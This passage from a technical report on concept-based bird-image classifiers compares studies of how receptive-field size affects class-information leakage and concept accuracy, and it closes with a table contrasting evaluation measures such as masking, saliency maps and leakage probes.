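| Receptive field | Species identified from scores | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 72% | 95.8% |
| 33 pixels | 43% | 90.4% |
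| 17 pixels | 32% | 84.0% |
| 9 pixels | 16% | 76.2% |

Much of the class information disappeared when each feature could use only a small patch, which suggests that this information had come from the wider context. Concept accuracy also fell, which Saralajew and colleagues explain by saying that very small patches cannot show shapes, patterns and colours that extend over several parts. Some of the fall may not be a real loss, though, because a model can score well on class-level labels by guessing concepts from the species. With 9-pixel patches the loss is real, since always predicting "absent" would be more accurate.

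The training method also affects the results. When the researchers trained the 33-pixel model jointly on concepts and species, the probe's accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

Raman and colleagues seem to reach a different conclusion about receptive fields, attributing locality leakage mainly to depth. On their synthetic images, leakage still reached 1.0 in seven-layer models when they kept the receptive field the same size at every depth. But locality leakage measures the effect of extreme changes to an image, whereas the other study's probe measures class information on ordinary photographs. Saralajew and colleagues also caution that replacing the network may change more than its receptive field.

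A probe does not show which part of the image a score comes from. The 33-pixel model's scores carried about as much class information as the true per-image labels, but the model predicted most tail concepts from other parts of the bird.

### The measures side by side

| Measure | Question it answers | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Does the score change when a region is hidden? | Part locations or boxes, a suitable fill and control masks | Which property of the region matters, and substitute evidence if only one region is hidden |
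| Saliency map | Which pixels seem to influence the score? | Access to the inside of the model | Errors of the method itself, and whether the score would survive without those pixels |
| Localisation score | Is the strongest evidence near the right part? | Part locations, and either a saliency method or a model with local features | Weaker and substitute evidence |
| Attribute substitution | Does the prediction follow a visible change? | Realistic altered pictures with checked labels | Which wrong evidence the model used |
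| Impurity scores | Do concept scores contain information about other concepts? | True concept labels for ordinary pictures | Which pixels the information comes from |
| Leakage probe | How much do the scores reveal about the label, and does the model use anything else? | Concept scores and true labels for ordinary pictures | Which pixels the information comes from |
| Receptive-field sweep | How much class information comes from beyond a small patch? | Several newly trained models | Whether the patch is on the right part, and what an existing model uses |
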